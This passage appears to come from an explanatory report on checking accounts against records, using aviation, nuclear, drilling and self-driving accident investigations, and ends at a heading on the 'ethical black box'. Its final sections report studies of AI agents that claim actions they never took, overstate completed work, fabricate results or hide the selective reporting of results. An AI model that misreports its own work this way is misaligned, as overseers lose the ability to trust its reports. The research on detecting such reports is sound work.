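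Neither recorder shows anything wrong with the aircraft before the relief first officer first said "I rely on God". The NTSB found that his control inputs caused the crash, but said the reason for them was "not determined". That is narrower than a finding of suicide, although many people took it as one.

The Egyptian investigators offered a mechanical explanation in a 200-page analysis. Three hydraulic actuators drive each of the 767's outboard elevators. If two of them fail in the same way, they can overpower the third and move the elevator to a position no pilot has commanded. According to Learmount, the Egyptians found such a double failure "consistent with the known and predicted behaviour of the aircraft". It could also explain the split between the elevators, since a captain pulling back might raise the left elevator while a failed right one stayed down. On this view, the relief first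 officer was struggling with a fault he had not caused.

The words are also less incriminating than they first seemed. Translators first translated the Arabic phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a man preparing to die, but later changed it to "I rely on God". EgyptAir and the Egyptian aviation authority told NTSB staff that ordinary Egyptians often say it when asking for God's help with a task. In the group that transcribed the recording, four of the five Arabic speakers heard the unintelligible comment before the phrase as something like "control it", one English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and the other five members could not make it out. If either reading were correct, somebody might have been reacting to a fault. An EgyptAir captain also reported that the autopilot had behaved oddly on a flight the day before the crash, though investigators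 did not interview him about it until February 2001.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly over whether a fault could have produced the recorded elevator movements. Under the double-failure theory, the failed elevator should move to a position that one working actuator could hold, and stay there as the aircraft speeds up. It should start to move back only when the force of the air exceeds about 130% of one actuator's normal strength. The NTSB compared this pattern with the recorded positions and found no evidence that a mechanical failure had caused the crash, Dawn reported.

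An elevator fault also doesn't explain why the throttles and fuel levers moved. A pilot might well close the throttles after an unexpected dive began, but they moved about a second before the elevators did. The recorder sampled different parameters at different moments, so such a short gap needs to be interpreted with care. Still, the throttle and autopilot data make the American explanation of the control movements more convincing. They don't establish a motive, and neither can the repeated phrase, because a frightened man trying to save the aircraft might have said the same thing.

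Even the captain's words are unclear at a critical moment. Five seconds after the fuel levers began to move, he said something transcribed as "Get away in the engines", followed by "shut the engines". The relief first officer answered, "It's shut." In English, this exchange could be an order and a reply, or part of an argument about something already done. The transcription group translated as literally as it could and left others to interpret what the speakers meant. Learmount wrote that the two countries' conclusions agreed only on the path the aircraft flew.

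### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025, a Boeing 787 bound for London crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground. India's accident investigation bureau published a preliminary report a month later. About three seconds after lift-off, the two fuel control switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, and both engines lost thrust. Skift's *Air India Crash* quotes a passage saying the switches moved one second apart. The voice recorder picked up one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel. Fortune (2025) reported that the other pilot answered that he had not.

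The exchange makes it very likely that at least one pilot noticed the cutoff as it happened, but it doesn't establish who or what caused the cutoff. The pilot who denied moving the switches may have told the truth, moved them without realising it, or lied. The pilot who asked the question could also have moved them. The bureau has told India's Supreme Court that the law forbids it to share the recording, so outsiders cannot listen to it.

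A mechanical explanation would have to account for both switches. The switches lock to prevent accidental movement, but the FAA warned in 2018 that the lock on similar switches could disengage. Air India had not carried out the recommended inspections because they were not mandatory, according to Aviation World's *Preliminary Report*. Nobody had reported a defect in this aircraft's fuel switches since 2023. In July 2026 the government told parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). Investigators were still examining the thrust control module, the larger cockpit unit that includes the switches. The finding makes a defective lock less likely but does not rule out other faults.

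On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the final report on Air India 171 was two to three weeks away (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026). The report had already missed an October target, and it had not appeared by 5 December. Petitioners want an independent inquiry, which the government opposes (Business Standard, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). The official findings so far cover the change in the switches' recorded positions, the loss of thrust, the pilots' exchange and the condition of the locks. The bureau has not said how or why the switches moved. In June 2026 it stressed that its preliminary report was never meant to assign blame (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026).

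### Which evidence counts for more

A measurement of an action usually outweighs someone's memory of it. If an Air India pilot had survived and remembered both fuel switches staying at RUN, investigators would have had good reason to doubt him, because the recorder had stored the switches' change of state and the engines had responded as if the fuel had stopped. The TWA crew's denial was harder to dismiss because no sensor had measured the flap lever. The NTSB reasoned from a loss of airspeed to extra drag, then to four extended slats, and finally to a pilot moving the lever. Each step was plausible, but a mistake in any one of them could have undermined the case against the crew.

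Memory can also help to correct a measurement. Gibson said he had levelled off at Mach 0.80, or 80% of the speed of sound. At 39,000 feet that is an indicated airspeed of 247.5 knots, but the recorder showed 240. He also remembered 252 knots just before the buzzing, when the recorder showed about 245. Because the two differences were almost the same, the NTSB concluded that the recorder had read about 7.5 knots too low, an error within its tolerance. It used Gibson's memory to correct the airspeed data but rejected his denial about the slats. That is reasonable if investigators judge each claim separately, since a pilot who is wrong about one may still be right about another.

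What a pilot says on a recording is still the pilot's own account. The Air India denial has the advantage that the pilot made it within seconds, before he could have read a report or taken advice, whereas the TWA crew first testified eight days after their dive. But a prompt answer can still be mistaken or false. When the recorded words fit more than one explanation, as in the EgyptAir cockpit, investigators have to test each explanation against the control data.

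When a recording is missing, much more depends on whether investigators believe the crew. The NTSB called Gibson's erasure of the tape "a factor we cannot ignore and cannot sanction". It found it hard to accept that he would have erased it out of habit after nearly losing the aircraft. But a captain who routinely erased his tapes might have done so whether or not anyone had touched the flap lever. The erased recording could even have helped the crew, for example if it had captured them wondering what had gone wrong.

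Francis McAdams, one of the three board members who decided the case, voted "reluctantly" for the finding about the slats. When the crew first testified, investigators had not yet analysed the flight data or run the simulator tests. The crew testified again in January 1980, but only about where the flight engineer had been. McAdams wanted the second session to start afresh, so that the pilots could respond to all the evidence, but the board refused. The test flight took place about eight months later, and the pilots never had a chance to answer its results under oath.

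## What can control-system logs show about what plant operators did?

The TWA investigators had to infer a pilot's command from its effects because no sensor recorded the flap lever's position. In power stations and other industrial plants, operators work largely through computers, which automatically store many of their commands. Investigators there often have the opposite problem, because the record may not include what each command did.

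### The main kinds of log

A large plant usually has several logs. The process historian is a database of timestamped measurements, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The alarm log records when a measurement crossed a set limit, and often when an operator acknowledged the alarm. A sequence-of-events recorder records when switches and circuit breakers open and close, to about a thousandth of a second, so engineers can tell which of several almost simultaneous failures came first. The operator action log stores commands from the control desk, such as starting a pump or changing a target temperature.

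Many control rooms also keep a handwritten logbook, where operators note what they did and sometimes why. These entries are still operators' own accounts of their actions, though usually written soon after the event. The computer's action log is better evidence that someone gave a command, but it may identify only the login used, which colleagues sometimes share. It normally doesn't record when people turn valves by hand elsewhere in the plant, and it cannot show which screen an operator was looking at.

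*Primary Response*, a chapter of a handbook on incident reporting, warns that extracting data from automatic logs takes considerable expertise, and that the level of detail in the logs limits what investigators can learn. For example, the computer at one American nuclear plant saved up to 192 preselected measurements every five seconds for 56 minutes around an event. As with flight data, a brief spike could fall between readings, and any measurement that nobody had selected in advance would be missing.

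### How these logs can mislead

Logs from different devices may run on different clocks. If the alarm log's clock is 20 seconds ahead of the action log's, an operator who closes a valve 10 seconds after an alarm will seem to have closed it 10 seconds before the alarm, as if he had caused the problem he was responding to. Investigators can correct this if they find an event that both devices recorded, as aviation investigators do with radio calls.

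A single fault can also set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, an event engineers call an alarm flood. The log may then contain the alarm that mattered, but this is poor evidence that the operator noticed it. If the logging equipment cannot keep up, entries may come out late or disappear.

A failed sensor can produce a steady, believable number. The plant's data historian stores the same false value the operator saw, so the record may support his account of why he acted but mislead investigators about the state of the plant. Faulty software can also create false records, as the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system did.

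People can also mistake an accurate reading for an instrument fault. On the afternoon of 28 March 1979, hydrogen exploded inside the containment building at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor had lost cooling water that morning. According to *Account of the Accident*, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, people in the control room heard a thud, and a chart there recorded a pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch. Michael Ross, a supervisor, looked at the chart within a minute or two but thought the instrument might have malfunctioned. Others thought the thud was a ventilation damper slamming. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day, although the sound and the chart together were good evidence that something violent had happened.

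Many historians also leave out small changes because, to save space, they store a measurement only when it differs from the last stored value by more than a set amount, called the dead-band. Suppose a historian checks the level in a tank every minute, with a dead-band of one percentage point. At 02:00 it stores 60.0%. The level stays there until 02:30, when a leak begins to lower it by 0.2 points a minute. The level is down exactly one point at 02:35, but the change must be more than that, so the historian stores nothing new until 02:36, when the level is 58.8%.

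| Time | Actual level (%) | Stored value (%) | Plot joining the stored points (%) | Plot holding the last stored value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 02:15 | 60.0 | | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| 02:30 | 60.0 | | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| 02:33 | 59.4 | | 58.9 | 60.0 |
| 02:36 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

The operator says, correctly, that the level began to fall at about half past two and that he sent a colleague to look for a leak at 02:33. If the software joins the stored points with a straight line, however, the level seems to have been falling since 02:00, and he seems to have ignored it for half an hour. If the software holds each value until the next one, he seems to have raised the alarm before anything had happened. The stored data show only that the level was within one point of 60% at every check before 02:36. A historian that also stored a reading every ten minutes,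 whether or not the level had changed, would have shown the fall starting at the right time.

### Three Mile Island

The accident began just after four in the morning, when pumps supplying water to the reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and opened a relief valve, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and another outlet. The water level eventually fell below the top of the core, and the exposed part was severely damaged.

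A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An investigator could make the same mistake with a log of commands, because an entry that reads "close relief valve" can be accurate while the valve is open. To find out whether the command worked, an investigator needs a separate measurement, from a position switch on the valve itself or from something the valve affects. The same problem occurs outside nuclear plants. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, could display "no dose" after giving a patient an overdose.

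At Three Mile Island, the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve helped indicate whether the valve was open. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled readings of around 230°F. He told the commission that he had expected the pipe to be hot because the valve had opened briefly, and that it usually ran hot anyway because of a small leak. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but he could have looked before the peak, so this doesn't prove that he misremembered. He had found readings of about 198°F in older logs, which supports what he said about the leak. The data show that he was wrong to believe the valve had closed, but not whether he sincerely believed it.

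The operators' most damaging decision was to cut back the emergency water supply. Two minutes into the accident, two pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the commission that the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, was rising so fast that he thought too much water was going in.

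The plant data confirm the rise in level on which he based his decision, but they also show that he drew the wrong conclusion from it. Pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which should have pointed to a leak, and steam forming in the reactor soon pushed still more water into the pressuriser. His explanation of his reasoning is still believable, because he had been trained to keep the system from filling completely with water.

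The alarm log was much less useful. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and Craig Faust, the other operator, told the commission he would have liked to have "thrown away the alarm panel". The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind, and at one point it jammed and lost information. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, gives another reason for the missing data, saying that an operator dumped the alarm data to clear the backlog and lost almost everything from a 90-minute period.

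Investigators were lucky to have another source, a data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily while the plant was starting up and never removed. Regulators did not require the recorder, but it preserved much of the information that investigators later used.

These records could not settle some disputes. Eight minutes into the accident, Faust found that two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier, and the commission could not determine whether they had forgotten to reopen them or somebody had closed them again by mistake. It also could not determine who had thought of closing the backup valve, which finally stopped the leak at 6:22. The manufacturer's representative remembered asking about that valve by telephone. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving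 for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try.

Pressure began to rise once the backup valve was shut. This is good evidence that the command took effect, but it doesn't show whose idea it was. To find out who knew what, investigators had to ask the people involved. When the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, resumed its inquiry into the flow of information in March 1980, it used existing records where it could and held further interviews to fill the gaps.

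### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the reactor's cooling pumps. At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds, a power surge destroyed the reactor.

That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible and relied on it in its first report, INSAG-1. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals also endorsed the emphasis on human error and assured the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

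The group changed its mind about several of the charges in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It drew on new analyses, including a Soviet commission's study of the plant's records and rules:

| The 1986 account | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| At 01:23:04 staff blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | They blocked it at 00:43:27, following procedures, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
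| Rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts for long | No such rule existed |
| Staff disabled protection linked to the steam drums at 01:19 | They changed a setting at about 00:36, and a backup protection against low water still worked |
| Staff left too few control rods in the core | Confirmed, but the danger was greater than the 1986 account had recognised, and staff had not known why it mattered |

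Only some of these corrections concern what the staff did and when. The supposed 700-megawatt rule came from statements Soviet experts made in the week after the Vienna meeting, and it was dropped because nobody could find it in the plant's documents. A power chart can show that a reactor ran at 200 megawatts, but investigators need the rules in force that night to call that a violation.

Even then, the answer can depend on which instrument is used. At 00:28, while the engineer was switching between two automatic control systems, the reactor's power collapsed. One recorder, which measured neutrons, showed zero for about five minutes, while another never went below 30 megawatts of heat. The operating rules defined a shutdown as a fall to zero power but did not specify which kind of power, so whether the staff broke the rules by raising the power again depended on which recorder one used. INSAG-1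 had blamed the collapse on operator error, but the Soviet commission could not establish the cause and found the data too incomplete and contradictory to judge the staff's response.

The charge about the control rods held up better. These rods absorb neutrons, which slows the nuclear reaction. The rules required a margin equivalent to at least 15 rods in the core, and analysts calculated that just before the test it was equivalent to only eight. They did this after the accident, at another power station, from readings that the Chernobyl computer had saved on magnetic tape at 01:22:30. The tape is strong evidence about the reactor, but it is very weak evidence about what the operator knew, because the control room had no direct display of the margin. The IAEA group thought it likely that the operator did not know its value.

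The computer's main event log, DREG, had serious gaps. It stored several hundred signals, many of them more than once a second, but not the reactor's power or the flow of coolant through individual channels. It tracked only nine of 211 control rods, once a minute. Computer restarts interrupted it three times in the last hour, for a total of about 18 minutes. An oscilloscope installed for the test recorded electrical changes much more precisely but was not synchronised with the computer. Investigators aligned the two records using events that appeared in both, mainly the closing of the turbine's valves and the pressing of the shutdown button.

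These records help show whether rising power prompted the staff to press the emergency shutdown button, as the 1986 Soviet account suggested it might have. The Soviet commission found no such rise during the test. Because DREG did not store power, the commission relied partly on a signal from the automatic control rods, which ended ten seconds before staff pressed the button. The first emergency signals for excessive power came at 01:23:43, three seconds after they pressed it. This order of events is strong evidence that staff were not responding to a power surge already under way, though the ten seconds without the control-rod signal leave a little more doubt.

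The commission said it could not establish why the engineer pressed the button. He may simply have been shutting the reactor down at the end of the test, or something may have worried him. He died of radiation sickness within weeks of the accident.

One of the studies printed in INSAG-7 stated that no computer model could produce such a surge within three seconds of the button being pressed. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, pointed out that DREG recorded these events in whole seconds. If it dropped the fractions, the button could have been pressed at 40.0 seconds past the minute and the emergency signals could have come at 43.9, almost four seconds later. His arithmetic was right, but the interval could also have been shorter than three seconds. If the button was pressed at 40.9 and the signals came at 43.0, the interval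 was only 2.1 seconds, which would make the surge harder to explain.

The button also shows how much a command's effect can differ from its purpose. Pressing it was meant to stop the reaction by sending the rods into the core. Each of the main rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully withdrawn there was about 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs neutrons much more strongly than graphite does, so for the first few seconds the reaction grew stronger at the bottom of the core. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, but they never did. The engineer's handwritten log records that there were severe shocks at 01:24 and that the rods stopped before reaching the bottom.

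The logged command at Chernobyl shows that the engineer ordered a shutdown at 01:23:40, but not what effect the order had on the reactor. The IAEA group concluded that inserting the rods had probably been decisive in destroying the reactor, but was not certain. The power surge was too fast for the plant's recorders, so analysts had to calculate it, starting from readings taken 70 seconds before the engineer pressed the shutdown button. In one study, varying the initial distribution of power in the core by 20% changed the later rate of increase from 400 to 1,000 megawatts per second. Another study agreed that the rods had distorted the reaction, but found the effect too small to damage the fuel without another cause.

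INSAG-7 still called some of the staff's actions "most ill judged", particularly the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But several of the specific accusations against them had depended on wrong times, rules that did not exist, or information the staff did not have.

### Deepwater Horizon

Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon disaster lacked most of the rig's own records. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later. But a contractor had been sending drilling data to shore throughout the day, which survived.

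The data covered a test that should have revealed the danger. To check that the well was sealed, the crew lowered the pressure inside it and watched for oil or gas pushing in from the rock. In a sealed well, the pressure should stay at zero after the crew releases it. The data show that the pressure built up again each time, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. The crew then checked a second pipe, the kill line, and saw no flow from it for 30 minutes. They judged the test a success at about eight o'clock, less than two hours before the explosion.

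Survivors said the crew saw the high pressure and discussed it, which is consistent with the data. Some of them said that a supervisor, who later died, explained it as a "bladder effect", in which heavy drilling fluid pressed on a closed rubber seal and raised the pressure below. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster rejected this explanation. Both pipes led to the same part of the well, so their pressures should have matched. Readings of 1,400 in one and zero in the other meant that something was wrong.

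The measurements show that the crew had a warning and that the well had not passed the test. They cannot show why the kill line read zero, because a blockage or a closed valve could produce the same reading. They also cannot show who first proposed the bladder effect or how many of the others believed it.

The data also show a later warning. Shortly after nine o'clock, the crew stopped the pumps for about six minutes, and drill-pipe pressure rose by roughly 250 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed level. The pressure reading was available on the driller's screen, but he died in the explosion, so investigators could not ask him whether he had seen it.

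## How much should agreement between an account and a record count?

Survivors of the Deepwater Horizon said that the crew had seen a high pressure reading and discussed it, and the drilling data show that the pressure was high. This match strongly supports their account of the pressure. It is much weaker evidence that the discussion took place, because the data would have shown high pressure whether or not anyone talked about it. The match would also be weaker evidence if the survivors had read about the data before they testified.

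### Bayes' rule

Probability theory offers a way to work out how far a record should change an investigator's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an article on the use of probability in trials, gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the chance that an account is true with the chance that it is false, before the investigator looks at the record. The posterior odds compare the same two chances afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the record if the account is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the account is false. With H for "the account is true", H′ for "the account is false" and E for the record, the rule is:

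P(H | E) / P(H′ | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)] × [P(H) / P(H′)]

Suppose the hotel-booking agent described earlier says it looked up Friday's price before it moved the booking. The investigator thinks this is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The hotel's access log contains a price request just before the change. The chance of finding such an entry was 90% if the agent looked up the price and 10% if it did not, since other software at the travel company may also request prices. The entry is therefore nine times as likely if the account is true, and the posterior odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

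A more sceptical investigator, who started at 10%, would have prior odds of 1 to 9 and end up at even odds. The log entry is equally strong evidence for both investigators, but they can still reasonably disagree. If the entry had been missing, the likelihood ratio would have been 10% divided by 90%, and the first investigator's estimate would have fallen from 50% to 10%. If the log would have contained the entry in any case, finding it could not have changed either investigator's estimate.

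Now suppose the agent wrote its account from the log. The agent would then report a price check whether the log was right or wrong. The log entry still multiplies the odds by nine, but the agent's agreement with it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the first investigator should stay at 90%. Counting the log and the account as separate evidence would multiply the odds by nine twice, giving 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

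Courts have made a similar mistake. Sally Clark, an Englishwoman, lost two baby sons, in 1996 and 1998. At her trial for murder, a paediatrician put the chance of one natural infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. The calculation assumed that the deaths were independent, although a genetic or environmental cause could have made a second death much more likely after the first. The court convicted Clark, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

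### Independent witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses who agree. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith, so the chance that Smith is guilty is 10%. Several witnesses who have not spoken to one another then all name Smith.

How much this should count depends on how accurate each witness is. Suppose each one names the real culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. The chance that a witness names Smith is 1 in 2 if he is guilty and 1 in 18 if he is innocent, which again gives a likelihood ratio of nine. The first witness to name Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, the second to 90%, and the third to almost 99%. But if the second and third are repeating what the first told them, the probability should stay at 50%.

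But independence alone is not enough. If the witnesses are guessing at random, each has a 10% chance of naming Smith whether or not he did it, so the probability that he did it stays at 10% even if twenty of them name him. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement helps only if each witness has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses would point to the truth even if all of them were habitual liars. Roche accepts later mathematical work that supports Lewis, at least for witnesses whose individual reports would not change the probability.

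The example also shows why specific details are useful. Two witnesses who are wrong will rarely pick the same innocent person out of nine, but they could easily agree by chance on a yes-or-no question. Similarly, an agent that correctly gives Friday's price to the penny without having seen a record of it provides better evidence than one that correctly says the price "did not rise".

### The Uber crash in Tempe

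On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator said that she had put her own phone in her purse before setting off and that her work phone was on the seat beside her. She said that moments before the crash she was attending to the tablet that operators used to interact with the driving system.

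Investigators had four main records to set beside this:

| Record | Kept by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Inward-facing video | Uber | Before the trip she put a phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from about six seconds to about one second before impact |
| Tablet log | Uber | She did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes, and it displayed nothing that required her to |
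| Streaming records | Content providers | Her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash was at 9:58 |
| Perception log | Uber | The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian |

The video alone doesn't rule out the operator's account, because the phone was out of the camera's view, just below the tablet, and she would have looked down to see either one. The tablet log distinguishes the two explanations better, because an operator using the tablet would probably have touched it. But she could have been looking at the route on its screen, which would have left no entry. The streaming records make the phone much more likely, though they can't show whether she was watching the programme or only listening to it. Together, the records are strong evidence against her account, and the NTSB concluded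 that her phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip.

None of these records was based on her statement, and each could have supported it. The tablet might have logged a touch at 9:57, for example, or the streaming might have stopped before she set off. Some are more independent than others, though. Uber kept three of the four and had an interest in whether investigators blamed the operator or its software. Police obtained the streaming records from companies that had no part in the crash. The Volvo's control modules also recorded the seconds just before and after the impact. The NTSB found that their data agreed with Uber's on how the car had moved, where the two overlapped.

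Another recording, the video from the forward-facing cameras, could have misled investigators in the operator's favour. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when investigators visited the road at the same hour, they found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond.

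The perception log was more useful for explaining what the car did. The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for a second, because Uber's engineers had built in the delay in case of a false alarm. Investigators could explain the delay because they had the design as well as the log.

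### Police officers who watch the video first

Aviation investigators usually interview pilots before letting them hear the cockpit recording. American police forces disagree about whether to do the same with body-camera footage. The Department of Justice lists three options: officers are never allowed to watch the footage, are always allowed to watch it before giving an account, or are allowed to watch it after an initial account, which they can then add to. According to Anderson (2025), some officers want to watch first because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility.

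*Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, by Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues, describes an experiment that gives some reason to worry about reports written from memory. Eleven officers took part in staged scenarios and each wrote a use-of-force report on one scenario from memory, then amended it after watching their own camera's recording. The original reports contained an average of 2.63 minor errors and 5.4 moderate ones, although the number varied widely between officers. MCCA (2024), an association of American police chiefs, cites the experiment in arguing that officers who must write from memory will make innocent mistakes.

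That is a good argument against treating every mistake as a lie. If honest officers often make several moderate errors in a report, finding one is weak evidence that an officer is lying. It is a weaker argument for letting officers watch the video before they write. Once an officer has corrected a report to match the video, the match is no longer evidence of how well he remembers the event. This matters most for things the camera missed, where his memory may be the only evidence. The experiment also had only eleven officers and no comparison group that watched before writing, so it can't show how watching first would have changed their reports.

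In a larger field experiment, about 100 Dutch officers worked in pairs to arrest a somewhat aggressive suspect in a training exercise, and each then wrote a report either before or after watching the footage. In an article for Police1, the researchers recommend letting officers watch after they have written an initial report. They warn that an officer who has seen the video may leave out details to avoid being caught in a mistake, or play down force that the camera did not capture.

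In *Write Before You Watch*, Farber proposes that officers write a first report from memory, watch the footage, and then explain any differences in a separate supplement. This seems the best option, since it lets officers correct their mistakes while preserving an account that the video could not have influenced.

### A model that reads its own transcript

An AI agent usually can't write its account of a run before seeing the record, because what it knows about the run comes from the transcript in its input. When it explains its actions, it is summarising that transcript.

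Suppose the hotel agent reads its transcript and reports that it looked up Friday's price, found it was the same as Thursday's, and moved the booking because the change would cost nothing extra. The price check and the change are both in the transcript the agent read, so their agreement with it is no further evidence that they happened. An investigator can compare them with the hotel's access log. This is a real test, but mainly of the transcript's accuracy, because the agent's summary would match the log only if the transcript did.

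Even if every logged action matches the account, the agent's stated reason is a separate claim. The agent may have checked the price as a routine step and been about to move the booking whatever it found. The transcript would look the same either way, so its likelihood ratio for the stated reason is about 1. Investigators could look up the rule that delayed the Uber car's braking, but nobody wrote a comparable rule for this agent's decision.

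An investigator can still test the agent's stated reason by checking something it implies that isn't in the transcript. If price was the reason, the agent should usually leave a booking alone when the new night costs more. The investigator could look for other customers' requests where the price had risen, or run the agent again with a higher price. If the agent still changed the booking, that would count against its explanation.

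Other text from the same agent is a poor substitute for such a test. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares the plan an agent wrote beforehand, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent wrote both the plan and the report, often with the plan still in its input when it wrote the report, so a match between them is weak evidence that it carried out the plan. It is harder to say whether the written reasoning in a transcript is any more independent.

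### How often agents' reports depart from their logs

Agents could make their reports agree with their logs by copying the logs, but they often fail to. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI attributed the false claims to training that rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

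Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that newer models still have the problem. They gave agents built on twelve models a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the logged tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. Their standard was generous, since a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as opened.

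In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate was 93.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released after the company's changes to training, and lowest, at 59%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

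Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This category is broader, since an unsupported claim may still be true.

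Some of the false reports that Yang and colleagues describe contain accurate evidence, but for a different claim. One agent sent off a repair to a website and then reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for the previous version, which was still running. That result would have appeared whether or not the repair had gone live, so it did not support the agent's claim.

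The researchers also built a program, FaithDetector, that compares a report with the log. It flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and about 2.2% of faithful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 39. About nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, which implies that roughly one in five of all the claims was unfaithful. If only one claim in a hundred were unfaithful, only about 28% of the claims flagged by a program with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be unfaithful.

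An agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the logs contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work. That sample is small, and even with a true error rate of 10%, 21 reports would contain no errors about one time in nine. But the difference makes sense if training has rewarded agents for appearing to succeed.

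Figures from different studies are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classed 10.3% of failures as *misrepresentation* of the agent's own actions, but this is a share of users' complaints and doesn't measure how often agents' reports are wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, so an apparent mismatch between an account and a log may come from a gap in the log.

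A report can also match the log and still mislead. *Beyond fabrication* describes agents that trained nearly identical models many times and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. An investigator who checked only the submitted scores would have found them in the logs. But the logs also contained the other training runs, and little of the claimed improvement remained without the improper selection.

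## Which traces of an AI system can confirm or refute its account?

Anyone checking an agent's report against its logs can use only what somebody decided to record. Roboticists were considering what to record several years before language-model agents came into wide use. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about their internal state.

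### The ethical black box

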